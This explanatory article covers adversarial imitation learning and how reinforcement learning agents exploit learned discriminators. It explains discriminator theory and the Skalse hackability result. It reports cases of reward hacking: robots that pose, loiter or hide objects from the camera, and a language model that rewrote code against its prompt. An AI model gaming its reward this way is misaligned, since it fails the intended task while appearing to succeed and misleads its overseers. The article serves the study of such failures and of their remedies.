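# Exploiting a learned discriminator: how reinforcement learning agents fool the model that rewards them, and why its score misleads when choosing checkpoints

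## What does it mean to use a learned discriminator as a reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes higher-scoring actions more likely. The program's rule for choosing its actions (or, for a language model, its text) is called the policy. In chess, the scoring rule can be as simple as one point for a win, but for many other goals nobody knows how to write such a rule. A common substitute is a learned discriminator, a second model that scores how much an output looks like examples of the wanted behaviour rather than like the policy's own output.

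Most people can tell a natural walk from a strange one, and recordings of people walking are easy to find, but nobody has a formula for "natural". Researchers in computer animation have tried rewarding symmetry, stability and low effort, but these rules help with only some movements, and the balance between them may need retuning for each new task. In *AMP*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) instead trained a discriminator to tell recorded motion clips from a simulated character's movements, and rewarded the character for movements that resembled the clips. A separate, simple reward covered the task, such as walking in a given direction or punching a target.

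Code has the same problem. Unit tests can check whether a bug fix works, but not whether the programmer would still recognise the program. In *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewarded only for passing the tests began rewriting the code from scratch, although the prompt explicitly told it not to. Human fixes are usually small, and the 22,000 human-written fixes in the training set show what "small" means without anyone having to define it. The general reason for learning from examples, according to *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021), is that for many real tasks a correct reward is tedious or impossible to design, while showing the right behaviour is often easy and cheap.

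These examples of wanted behaviour are called demonstrations, and they can come from a human, an expert program or, for language models, a stronger teacher model. The true reward measures whether the policy achieved the intended goal. It is usually unavailable during training, which is why experimenters use a discriminator. They often keep a stand-in for the true reward, called the gold reward, which the policy never trains on, and use it afterwards to measure how well the policy did.

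Reward hacking means raising the reward used in training while the true reward stagnates or falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies language models that earn reward when a checking program accepts their answers. It defines reward hacking as a rise in the share of answers the checker accepts while the share of correct answers falls. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) defines it as optimising for the checker's acceptance criteria instead of the intended task. Both definitions also apply when a discriminator replaces the checking program.

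### The training loop

The standard recipe comes from Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They gave the learner a fixed set of recorded runs by an expert and nothing else: no reward of any kind, and no chance to ask the expert for more. The obvious use for such recordings is to copy them, by training the policy to predict the expert's action in each situation. That tends to need a lot of data. A small mistake puts the policy in a situation the expert never met, where it has nothing to copy, and the mistakes compound. The alternative is to turn the recordings into a reward, with a loop that goes like this:

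1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the pairs of situation and action.
2. Train the discriminator for a step on those pairs and on pairs from the demonstrations. Its output D, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that a pair came from the demonstrations. The policy's own pairs are the negatives, the examples that the discriminator learns to score low.
3. Give the policy a reward of −log(1 − D) for each pair, and update it towards actions that bring in more of this reward over the rest of the run.
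4. Go back to step 1 with the new policy.

The reward is small for a pair that looks like the policy's own work and large for one that looks like the expert's: about 0.11 at D = 0.1, 0.69 at D = 0.5 and 4.6 at D = 0.99. The signs are reversed in the original paper, where D is the probability that a pair came from the policy, and the policy minimises a cost of log D. Swapping the two labels turns this cost into the reward in step 3, which is how Orsini and colleagues write it.

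In step 3, an action gets credit for the scores that come after it, so the policy can learn to take actions that score low now but lead to high scores later. Ho and Ermon used an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy, because a large update based on a noisy gradient estimate could make the policy much worse.

The researchers tested the loop on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to running with a humanoid body. These benchmarks come with their own cost functions, which provided a true reward. The researchers used it to train the experts and grade the imitators, but not to train the imitators. On the physics tasks other than the small classic ones, the imitators almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. The humanoid imitator matched its expert at every size of demonstration set, while plain copying never got past 60%.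 Copying did better on one task, Reacher, where it needed fewer demonstrations. The method, usually called adversarial imitation learning, can work very well, so people had good reason to adopt it despite the later failures.

### The same loop for language models

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies the loop to text. The demonstrations are about 200,000 answers by the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, a proprietary model that returns text but not the probabilities behind it. The policy is the student, a smaller open model trained to answer like the teacher.

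Their discriminator starts as a copy of the student with one extra output layer, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. This number is a score with no upper or lower limit, where the robotics version had a probability. Training works on pairs. For each prompt the discriminator scores the teacher's response and the student's response, and its loss is

−log σ(score of teacher's response − score of student's response),

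where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Minimising the loss pushes the teacher's scores up relative to the student's. An ordinary yes-or-no classifier is possible here too, but in the one comparison that Ye and colleagues ran, with a student of 3 billion parameters, the pairwise loss gave the better student (48.9 against 47.9 on their main test, as graded by GPT-4o).

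The training algorithm then updates the student to raise its score, using a policy gradient. It samples responses, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. It cannot trace the score back through the student's words because each word is a random draw and not a smooth function of the model's weights. The method used here, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides by the spread of the scores. Each result depends on how a response scores relative to the others in its group, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Implementations usually add a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model.

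In a warm-up before the adversarial training, the student spends one pass over the data learning to imitate the teacher's answers, and the discriminator trains on the same data. A student with 7 billion parameters scored 50.8 with both warm-ups, 49.7 without its own, and 49.0 without the discriminator's, which is slightly below the 49.2 from plain imitation. Ye and colleagues attribute the drop from skipping the student's warm-up to the discriminator telling the student's answers from the teacher's too easily at the start.

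The training loop has no built-in signal for when to stop, so researchers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training and pick one at the end. In these runs, they saved a checkpoint every 50 steps for about 2,400 steps, which gave close to fifty candidates per run.

### What the ideal discriminator computes

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) derives the score that a perfect discriminator would give, assuming unlimited data and no limit on the functions it can represent. Adversarial imitation borrowed its discriminator from this paper, which is about image generation. The paper compares the generator and discriminator to counterfeiters and police, each improving because the other does.

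Pick one possible output x. Write p(x) for its probability among the demonstrations and q(x) for its probability among the policy's outputs. In training, the discriminator gains log D whenever x turns up as a demonstration and log(1 − D) whenever x turns up as a negative. With equal numbers of both, what it stands to gain at x is

p(x) log D + q(x) log(1 − D).

To find the best D, set the derivative to zero: p(x)/D = q(x)/(1 − D). Solving for D gives

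D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The optimal discriminator is D*(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) is the probability of output x among the demonstrations and q(x) is its probability among the negatives, which come from the policy. The odds D*/(1 − D*) therefore equal p(x)/q(x), called the density ratio, and the log-odds equal log(p(x)/q(x)). The reward −log(1 − D*) equals log(1 + p(x)/q(x)), so it also rises with the density ratio and depends on nothing else.

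The formula has no term for whether x achieves the goal. An output scores well when it is common among the demonstrations and rare in the policy's current behaviour, so the same output loses score as the policy produces more of it. If the policy matches the demonstrations perfectly, D* is 1/2 everywhere and every output earns the same score of log 2, about 0.69. The formula does not determine a score for outputs that neither source produces.

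Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the two distributions match at the optimum, and that training gets there if both models have enough capacity and the discriminator becomes optimal at every step. Real training meets neither condition exactly. It alternates small updates to the two models, which keeps the discriminator close to optimal as long as the policy changes slowly enough.

The pairwise discriminator has the same ideal. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, a paper from Meta AI, give a short proof. Take two responses i and j to the same prompt, and let d be the score of i minus the score of j. A comparison with i from the teacher and j from the student occurs with probability p(i)q(j), and pushes d up. The reverse comparison occurs with probability p(j)q(i), and pushes d down. The pushes balance when

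d = log [p(i)q(j) / (p(j)q(i))] = log(p(i)/q(i)) − log(p(j)/q(j)).

So the ideal score is again the log of the density ratio, plus a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. The constant doesn't affect training because GRPO subtracts it out, but it means a score of 3 on one prompt can't be compared with a score of 2 on another.

Their worked example has two kinds of response, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, while the student gives A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time. The density ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for A and 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 for B, so the ideal gap between their scores is log 4 − log(1/4) = log 16, or about 2.77. Counting comparisons gives the same gap. In 64% of random pairs, the teacher's response is A and the student's is B. In 4%, the teacher's is B and the student's is A. The remaining 32% compare two responses of the same kind, so they carry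 no information about the gap. The odds in favour of A are therefore 64 to 4, or 16 to 1, and their log is log 16.

With a classifier in place of the pairwise scorer, D* would be 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. What the policy receives then depends on how the designer turns D into a reward, and the choice decides which measure of mismatch between policy and demonstrations the policy ends up reducing:

| Reward | for A | for B | gap | Measure of mismatch |
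|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.61 | 0.22 | 1.39 | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.39 | −1.39 | 2.77 | KL divergence of the policy from the demonstrations |
| D | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Vincze–Le Cam divergence |

The correspondences hold only for an ideal discriminator, and Orsini and colleagues add that the first two rows also require all episodes to have the same length. They also note that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded and penalizes the policy equally for doing what the demonstrator never does and for leaving out some of what the demonstrator does, while the KL divergence penalizes the first far more than the second. Damani and colleagues chose plain D because it stays between 0 and 1, and multiplied it by the result of the unit tests so that a patch that fails them gets no reward, however human it looks.

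### Who wrote it, or which is better?

A reward model is any learned model whose score serves as the reward, so a discriminator used this way is one kind of reward model. The better-known kind in language models comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people say which of two responses they prefer and a model learns to predict their choices. This preference model is easy to confuse with a pairwise discriminator because the two can share an architecture and even the Bradley–Terry loss.

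A preference model learns from judgements of which response is better, whereas a discriminator learns from labels that record who wrote each response. The teacher's response is labelled the winner of every pair regardless of quality, so even when the student writes the better answer, the discriminator learns to score it lower. The discriminator can also use any feature that separates the two sources. Damani and colleagues warn that a discriminator given raw text can rely on verbosity, word choice or formatting, and they reduce its inputs to the features they want the policy to match.

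Their bug-fixing experiment shows how much the two questions can differ. One version of the model was trained on the discriminator's score alone, without the unit tests. It learned to make small, human-looking edits, but its fixes became no more accurate. All the demonstrations were fixes by human programmers, so the discriminator could in principle have learned to recognize correctness. But correctness is only implicit in the text, unlike the size of an edit, and the discriminator's score evidently reflected too little of it to help.

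The two kinds of model also differ in whether the ideal score depends on the policy. If people prefer response i to response j nine times out of ten, the ideal preference score for i is log 9 higher than for j, however often the policy writes either of them. The ideal discriminator score has q(x) in the denominator, so it changes when the policy changes.

### Frozen and co-trained discriminators

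Because of that dependence on the policy, it matters whether the discriminator keeps learning. A frozen discriminator is trained beforehand and stays unchanged while the policy trains against it. Ye and colleagues note that the preference models in human-feedback training are typically used this way too. A co-trained discriminator is updated throughout training on the policy's latest outputs, as in both loops above.

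In the example with A and B, suppose the student learns from the gap of 2.77 until it gives A 80% of the time, as the teacher does. An ideal discriminator co-trained with the student now compares two identical distributions, so the gap is zero. If the student overshoots and gives A 95% of the time, the density ratio is 0.84 for A and 4 for B. The gap becomes −1.56, and the reward pulls the student back towards B.

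A frozen discriminator keeps scoring A 2.77 higher throughout training, so the policy that maximizes its reward always answers A, which the teacher does not do. The scores were correct for the student at the start of training, but the student has since changed.

A KL penalty towards the original student can stop the slide. In this toy case, a penalty of weight 1 on the raw scores would stop it at 80%, because the optimum multiplies each original probability by its density ratio, and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Practical penalties are much weaker, and Ma and colleagues set theirs at 0.001.

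Real discriminators also make errors, and policies learn to exploit these errors when the discriminator is frozen. Co-training the discriminator with the policy creates another difficulty, because the reward changes after every policy update. Ma and colleagues try to stabilize the reward by keeping some of the student's older responses among the negative examples.

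## Why can an agent fool the discriminator without doing the task?

In the best case, an agent can't fool the discriminator without doing the task. Suppose training continues until an ideal discriminator can't tell the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. The policy must then behave like the demonstrator, so if the demonstrator does the task, the policy does too.

Ho and Ermon make this exact with the occupancy measure, ρ(s, a), which is how often a policy meets situation s and takes action a, with later steps in a run counting for less. These values form a table for each policy. Dividing ρ(s, a) by its total over all actions in s gives the probability of choosing a in s, so two policies with the same table are the same policy. The total true reward is a weighted sum over the table, Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a). A policy that matches the demonstrator's table therefore gets the demonstrator's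 true reward whatever r is, and r never has to be written down.

A near match between the two tables is almost as good as an exact one. In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu, Li and Yu (2020) prove that if the tables differ by at most ε, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence or one of several relatives, the policy's true reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most a constant times √ε/(1 − γ). The discount factor γ sets how fast later rewards lose weight, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, which is 100 when γ = 0.99. The bound for plain copying contains the square of that number, 10,000, because copying errors compound.

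The table needs to include actions. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation from recordings without actions, warns that an agent that matches only how often the expert encounters each situation won't necessarily behave like the expert. For example, runners going clockwise and anticlockwise round a circular track visit the same places equally often.

Even an ideal discriminator's score can't stand in for the goal. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that the true reward can't be recovered from that score without further assumptions. The guarantee depends entirely on the policy matching the demonstrated behavior, and a real discriminator can give high scores to a policy that is far from doing so.

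### Any difference will do

The discriminator can distinguish the policy's data by a feature unrelated to the task. In robotics, where the discriminator often sees camera images, that feature might be the lighting.

Żołna, Reed and colleagues argue in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) that this problem gets worse as the policy improves. Early in training, the robot fails at the task and the expert succeeds, so the discriminator can easily tell them apart by whether the task gets done. As the robot succeeds more often, this difference shrinks and the discriminator has to rely on whatever other differences remain.

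The density ratio shows why. If the task features and the irrelevant features vary independently within each group, the ideal log-odds split into a sum:

log(p/q) = log(p/q for the task features) + log(p/q for the irrelevant features).

Suppose the block is in the air in 95% of the expert's images and 5% of the robot's, while the lamp is bright in 90% of the expert's images and 50% of the robot's. Lifting the block then raises the log-odds that an image is the expert's by 5.9, and a bright lamp raises them by 2.2. If the robot improves until it lifts the block in 90% of its images, lifting adds only 0.7, while a bright lamp still adds 2.2, even though the robot has no control over the lamp.

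A random lamp mostly adds noise, which averages out over many runs. A constant difference does more damage. Suppose the robot's gripper was dark in the demonstrations and is light now, and the light colour alone lowers the discriminator's log-odds by 8. Without the colour difference, an image with log-odds of 4 would earn a reward −log(1 − D) of 4.02, and one with log-odds of −4 would earn 0.02. With the colour difference, they earn 0.02 and 0.000006. The good image still scores higher, but only by about 0.02 instead of 4, so the policy loses most of the signal it needs.

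Żołna and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms, using 100 human demonstrations per task. A standard adversarial imitator could learn to lift a block, but it failed when they added other objects to the scene. It also got worse at lifting when they changed the gripper's colour between the demonstrations and training. This happened even though they had randomly altered the training images to make the discriminator less sensitive to such details. When they trained the discriminator to ignore irrelevant features, the imitator solved the task.

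In these experiments, the robot received an uninformative reward and failed to learn, but it didn't exploit the discriminator. A policy can exploit the discriminator when it can control the feature that the discriminator relies on.

### The robot that hovers

Here is an invented example. A robot must put a block in a box, and a discriminator scores the last image of each attempt using two yes-or-no features: a = 1 if the arm is over the box, and b = 1 if the block is in it. Every demonstration ends with the block in the box and the arm above it. The untrained robot's attempts all end with neither. After training on these two groups, the discriminator computes

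log-odds = −4 + 4a + 4b.

It separates the two groups almost perfectly. There are two more ways for an attempt to end, though, and the discriminator has seen neither:

| Last image | a | b | Log-odds | D | Task done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm over box, block inside | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.982 | yes |
| Arm over box, block elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | no |
| Arm elsewhere, block inside | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | yes |
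| Arm elsewhere, block elsewhere | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0.018 | no |

Suppose the reward is D itself. The robot can hover over the box without touching the block, which is easy and earns 0.50 every time, or it can make a real attempt. If 20% of real attempts succeed, with the arm finishing over the box, and the rest end with a = b = 0, a real attempt earns 0.2 × 0.982 + 0.8 × 0.018 = 0.21 on average.

Reinforcement learning makes the behaviour with the higher average reward more common. If the robot hovers in a fraction h of its runs, its average reward is 0.21 + 0.29h and its success rate is 0.2(1 − h). As h increases, the reward rises and the success rate falls, until the robot always hovers, receives an average reward of 0.50 and never puts a block in the box. By the usual definition, this is reward hacking. It requires no intent or clever plan, only a reliable half-success that gets more reward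 on average than an unreliable attempt at full success. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes, and in several of them the system likewise satisfies the letter of its reward without doing the task.

If practice raised the robot's success rate above 50%, real attempts would earn more reward than hovering, and the robot could learn to stop hovering. But it gets less practice the more it hovers.

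The outcome also depends on how the designer turns the same discriminator's output, D, into a reward. With −log(1 − D), hovering gets 0.69 and a real attempt gets 0.82 on average, because this formula gives a large reward for a rare success. A robot that succeeds 20% of the time would therefore keep trying. Hovering would be better only if its success rate were below about 17%. With the log-odds as the reward, hovering gets 0 and a real attempt gets −2.4, so hovering is again the better choice.

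### Scores for unfamiliar behaviour

The training data did not determine hovering's score of 0.50. Log-odds of −4 + 8b or −4 + 8a would fit the same two groups equally well, but the first gives hovering a score of 0.018 and the second gives it 0.982. A training method that tends toward small weights splits the weight evenly between a and b, which is reasonable when the two always occur together, but no example showed which one mattered.

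Gaps like this are unavoidable. Ho and Ermon point out that a finite set of demonstrations in a large environment leaves most pairs of situation and action with a count of zero. A policy that matched those counts exactly could never do anything the expert hadn't done in the recordings. They therefore relax the exact match and use a neural network as the discriminator, which gives similar inputs similar scores. This generalization lets a policy learn from a handful of recordings, but it also gives hovering partial credit because it resembles a success.

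Even if the discriminator's errors on unfamiliar behaviour are as often too low as too high, training favours behaviours that the discriminator overrates. This is because training selects for high scores, which can come from either good behaviour or scoring errors. If 1,000 behaviours have equal true merit, and each is scored with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest-scoring behaviour is overrated by about 3.2 on average. With only ten behaviours, the figure is about 1.5. Real training doesn't try 1,000 options and take the top one, and real errors aren't independent, but a more extensive search still tends to favour overrated behaviour more strongly.

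The discriminator is most likely to make large errors where it has few examples, and training moves the policy away from the outputs that supplied the original negatives. For hovering, the ideal score is undefined when p and q are both zero. Once the robot starts hovering, q is positive while p is still zero, so the ideal D is 0. A frozen discriminator still gives hovering a score of 0.50, but retraining it on the hovering images would lower that score.

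### Limited capacity and limited data

In the hovering example, the discriminator could have represented the goal, since −4 + 8b depends only on whether the block is in the box. Now suppose the camera doesn't show the inside of the box. The discriminator then receives a but not b, so it gives a hovering arm and a completed task the same score, however many demonstrations it is trained on.

In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) study what a discriminator can miss when it judges an image generator. They start from the fact that no real discriminator has the capacity or the data that the ideal case assumes.

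An unlimited discriminator with limited data is useless because it can memorize the sample and reject everything else, including new outputs from a perfect imitator. Arora and colleagues show that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions and a finite sample from it is log 2, the largest possible value. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) similarly proves that no imitation method can learn from a reasonable number of samples if the only restriction on the discriminators is a cap on the size of their outputs.

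Real discriminators are limited, so they measure a weaker quantity that Arora and colleagues call the neural net distance. In its simplest form, this is the largest difference in average score that any discriminator in a given family can produce between two sources. This distance does generalize, meaning that with a number of training examples roughly proportional to p, the number of parameters in the discriminator, the distance measured on those examples is close to the distance between the full distributions.

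However, this distance can be close to zero for two very different distributions. Arora and colleagues prove that discriminators with p parameters can't distinguish a rich distribution from a list of about p/ε² examples drawn from it. Here ε is the difference in score that counts as negligible, and the formula omits constants and logarithms. Giving the discriminator more examples doesn't help, because the limit is its capacity. A generator could therefore fool the discriminator by repeating a fixed set of examples.

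How much this matters in practice is less clear. For a million parameters and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 100 million examples, which is a large repertoire. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) tested for the effect in image generators of the time, using the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, there is an even chance that two share a birthday, although there are 365 possible birthdays. Similarly, near-duplicates in a small batch of images show that the generator has a small repertoire. The repertoires were rather small, especially for generators with better-looking images, and their size grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's capacity. The researchers called the experiments on capacity rough and wanted more extensive ones.

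Xu and colleagues carry the argument over to imitation learning and ask about true reward instead of diversity. Their extreme case is a family of discriminators that give every input the same score. The distance between any policy and the expert is then zero, however badly the policy performs. For less extreme cases they prove a bound that has, in simplified form, this shape:

shortfall in true reward ≤ C/(1 − γ) × (policy limits + sampling error + optimization error).

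The three errors in brackets come from how closely the available policies can match the expert, from the finite data, and from imperfect training. C measures how well the discriminators can express the true reward. It is the smallest total size of the weights needed to write the true reward as a weighted sum of discriminators plus a constant. If the true reward can't be written this way, the theorem gives no guarantee. This happens when the camera can't see into the box, because no combination of functions of a equals b.

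A richer family of discriminators makes C smaller but increases the sampling error, so the family can be too small or too large. Xu and colleagues found signs of this trade-off on simulated movement tasks. They added a penalty that discourages the discriminator's output from changing sharply with its input, which in effect shrinks the family. Moderate penalties gave better imitators than a very strong penalty or none. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) describes the same trade-off for image generators but takes the more optimistic view that several methods already in use balanced the two well.

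### Flawed demonstrations

All of this assumes that the demonstrations show the task done well. If they don't, an agent that matches them perfectly will reproduce their flaws, even with a perfect discriminator. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) lists this as a weakness of Ho and Ermon's method, which learns a suboptimal policy when the demonstrations are suboptimal.

Suppose the person operating the robot misses the box in 10% of the recordings, leaving the arm above the box and the block on the table. The demonstrations then include images of the arm hovering like this. If the policy hovers in only 1% of its runs, the ideal discriminator gives such an image D = 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01) = 0.91, which rewards the policy for hovering more often. The score falls to 1/2 when hovering reaches 10%, and a policy that matches the demonstrations stays there. The robot then fails as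 often as the operator did, and the discriminator's score does not distinguish those failures from the successes.

### Is any imperfect reward safe to maximize?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a discriminator can miss some distinctions and still never prefer a worse policy to a better one.

They compare two reward functions, which here are the true reward and a proxy, the reward used in training. Write J(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

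J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy is unhackable over a set of policies if moving to a policy in that set with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward. The hovering robot's discriminator is hackable because switching from always attempting the task to always hovering raises the discriminator's reward from 0.21 to 0.50 but lowers the success rate from 20% to zero.

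A proxy reward can omit part of the task and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room has a true value of 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

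The first proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random, because it can then score a worse robot above a better one. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a true value of 1, but the proxy gives it 0. A robot that cleans only the attic half the time and nothing otherwise has a true value of 0.5, and the proxy gives it 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their result covers any environment with finitely many situations and actions, and all stochastic policies, which choose actions with fixed probabilities in each situation. Two reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. (The paper's abstract mentions only the second possibility.) A proxy that ranks policies exactly as the true reward does is as hard to specify as the true reward, and an agent can't learn anything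 from a proxy that values all policies equally.

The argument is easiest to follow for a robot that can toss a coin at the start of a run and then stick to one plan:

1. Suppose that two rewards are unhackable and that neither is constant. Take a policy that is best under both and a policy that is worst under both.
2. Mix them, playing the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, each reward rises steadily from its minimum to its maximum.
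3. Any other policy π therefore equals some mixture under the first reward, say the one with λ = α, and some mixture under the second, with λ = β.
4. If α is smaller than β, pick a mixture halfway between them. It beats π under the first reward and loses to π under the second, so the pair is hackable after all. The same works with α and β swapped.
5. So α must equal β for every policy, which means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

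The proof is more technical for policies that choose afresh at every step, but it also relies on total reward being a weighted sum of how often each action is taken in each situation. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. But if we consider only a finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The theorem doesn't show how to find such a proxy, and there is no particular reason to expect a discriminator trained on demonstrations to be one.

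The theorem is about whether a proxy can be hacked, and Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They call their own definition arguably too strict, because one misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference in true reward is tiny or training would never reach either policy. Their example is a dishwashing robot that could, in principle, solve climate change. That behaviour would have a low proxy reward and a high true reward, so it can make the proxy hackable, but no robot will discover it while learning to wash dishes. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies by hand for nine settings and saw hacking in five.

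The hovering robot also shows that a hackable proxy doesn't always get hacked. If the robot had the same discriminator but started with a 60% success rate, a real attempt would earn 0.60 on average and hovering would still earn 0.50. Training would then favour the real task, and the robot would learn to put the block in the box even though the proxy is as hackable as before.

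## Which shortcuts have agents found?

The hovering robot is a made-up example, but researchers have recorded real policies that pose, hide or loiter to collect reward. They have also described failures in which the policy exploited nothing but received a reward too uninformative to learn from. In both cases the robot doesn't do the task, and papers often treat the two as one problem. The training reward helps to tell them apart, because it climbs when a policy exploits the discriminator and stays low when the discriminator rejects whatever the policy does.

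### Memorized block positions

Żołna and colleagues trained an imitator that could lift a block when it was the only one on the table, but not when two others were there. The extra blocks were irrelevant to the task, and the robot looked the same in the demonstrations and in training, yet the discriminator reached perfect accuracy. With only 100 demonstrations, it could memorize the blocks' starting positions in each one and classify any other arrangement as the imitator's.

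To check this, the researchers started the robot's practice runs from block positions copied from the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use the positions to tell the robot from the human. The imitator did much better. The researchers also collected 25 more demonstrations and kept them out of training. The discriminator's scores approached 1 for the demonstrations it had trained on but fell below 0.5 for the new ones, which means it classified a human's successful lifts as the robot's.

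In another test, the researchers replaced the discriminator with a rule that gave 1 to every demonstration frame and 0 to every robot frame. A discriminator would give the same scores if it relied on an irrelevant cue that perfectly separated the two. With a single block, robots trained on this rule earned about half as much true reward as robots trained with the researchers' method. With the extra blocks, robots trained on the rule averaged under 5 points out of a possible 200. They probably learned something in the single-block case because the training algorithm mixed the demonstrations, with their scores of 1, into the robot's own experience.

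This is a useless signal, because the robot couldn't choose where the blocks started.

The researchers' remedy, TRAIL, relies on frames in which only irrelevant features could reveal the source. The first ten frames of each episode work well, because neither the human nor the robot has done much yet. A discriminator that can still sort these frames must be using something like colour or block positions. If G is the log-likelihood that a discriminator normally maximizes, TRAIL's discriminator maximizes

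G(frames from whole episodes) − G(first frames),

and the second term applies only while its accuracy on the first frames is at least one half. Training therefore favours telling the episodes apart but penalizes telling their openings apart, until the discriminator does no better than guessing on the openings. General-purpose regularization can't make this distinction. The discriminator has to see where blocks are to recognize a lift, and it should ignore only the blocks that don't matter.

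Żołna and colleagues compared TRAIL with a standard imitator to which they had added early stopping. Early stopping restarts an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed high for ten steps, so that successful behaviour rarely ends up among the negatives. TRAIL uses it too. The robot earned one point for every step in which the block was up, to a maximum of 200, so the results are not success rates:

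| Task | Randomly distorted images | Standard method with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | yes | about 165 | about 155 |
| One block | no | about 115 | about 165 |
| Two extra blocks | yes | about 30 | about 180 |
| Two extra blocks | no | about 5 | about 10 |

The constraint made a large difference when there were extra blocks, but only when combined with the distorted images. TRAIL also matched the human operators on stacking and insertion tasks, where the standard method without early stopping failed.

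TRAIL's main limitation is that somebody has to find suitable frames. Żołna and colleagues concede that this could be difficult or impossible in tasks where the irrelevant differences change over time. In their 2026 work on code, Damani and colleagues pursue the same goal more directly, using hand-picked features.

### Posing and hiding from the camera

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) records policies that exploited a learned reward. The reward model predicted the true reward from camera images. It was trained on recorded attempts at every stage of skill, from random movement to expert performance, each labelled with its true reward. The model had the same weakness with unfamiliar behaviour as a discriminator, although it was not one.

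The policies found images that the model overrated. A simulated two-legged walker struck a walking pose and stopped moving. An arm that was supposed to lift a banana-shaped object dropped it, but the predicted reward stayed high because the gripper had moved out of the camera's view. On a stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects. Xu and Denil give these as illustrations and don't report how often each behaviour occurred. They also trained several reward models and used the lowest prediction. This helped the walker at first, but its performance soon deteriorated.

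They then added a discriminator to cancel the predicted reward for images unlike the labelled ones. Trained in the usual way, with all the robot's images as negatives, the discriminator overfitted to the labelled images and cancelled too much of the reward. On the lifting task, policies trained with and without this discriminator performed about equally poorly, because the predicted reward was too low with it and too high without it. A graph of task performance would not have revealed this difference.

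Xu and Denil's solution starts from the observation that an improving robot produces some successes, so its images shouldn't all count as failures. They assume that a fixed share η of them are good. The loss on the bad images can then be estimated without knowing which ones they are:

(1 − η) × loss on bad images = loss on all the robot's images − η × loss on known good images.

Each loss here is the penalty for labelling those images as bad. The known good images are the demonstrations or, when the discriminator checks a reward model, the labelled images. With η = 0.5, the lifting policy performed about as well as one trained on the true reward.

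The same change improved ordinary adversarial imitation. On the lifting task, the standard discriminator increasingly rejected demonstrations it hadn't trained on, much as in TRAIL's test, while the new one kept accepting them. But the new discriminator classifies everything as a failure if η is too low and as a success if η is too high. Xu and Denil tuned η by hand and kept it fixed during training, although the real share of good images rises as the robot improves.

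### Staying alive and ending early

Some shortcuts don't require the discriminator to make any mistake. A policy collects reward at every step, so its total depends on the length of the episode and on each step's score. The usual reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so every extra step increases the total, while another common choice, log D, is always negative, so extra steps reduce it.

Suppose a robot can finish its task in 50 steps with D = 0.5 at each step. It can also loiter for 1,000 steps at D = 0.1, or fail in a way that ends the episode after 5 steps, also at D = 0.1. Without discounting, the totals are:

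| Behaviour | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish in 50 steps | 35 | −35 | 0 |
| Loiter for 1,000 steps | 105 | −2,303 | −2,197 |
| Fail after 5 steps | 0.5 | −11.5 | −11 |

The first formula makes loitering the best choice (survival bias), and the second makes failing quickly the best choice (termination bias). Only the third makes finishing the task the best choice here.

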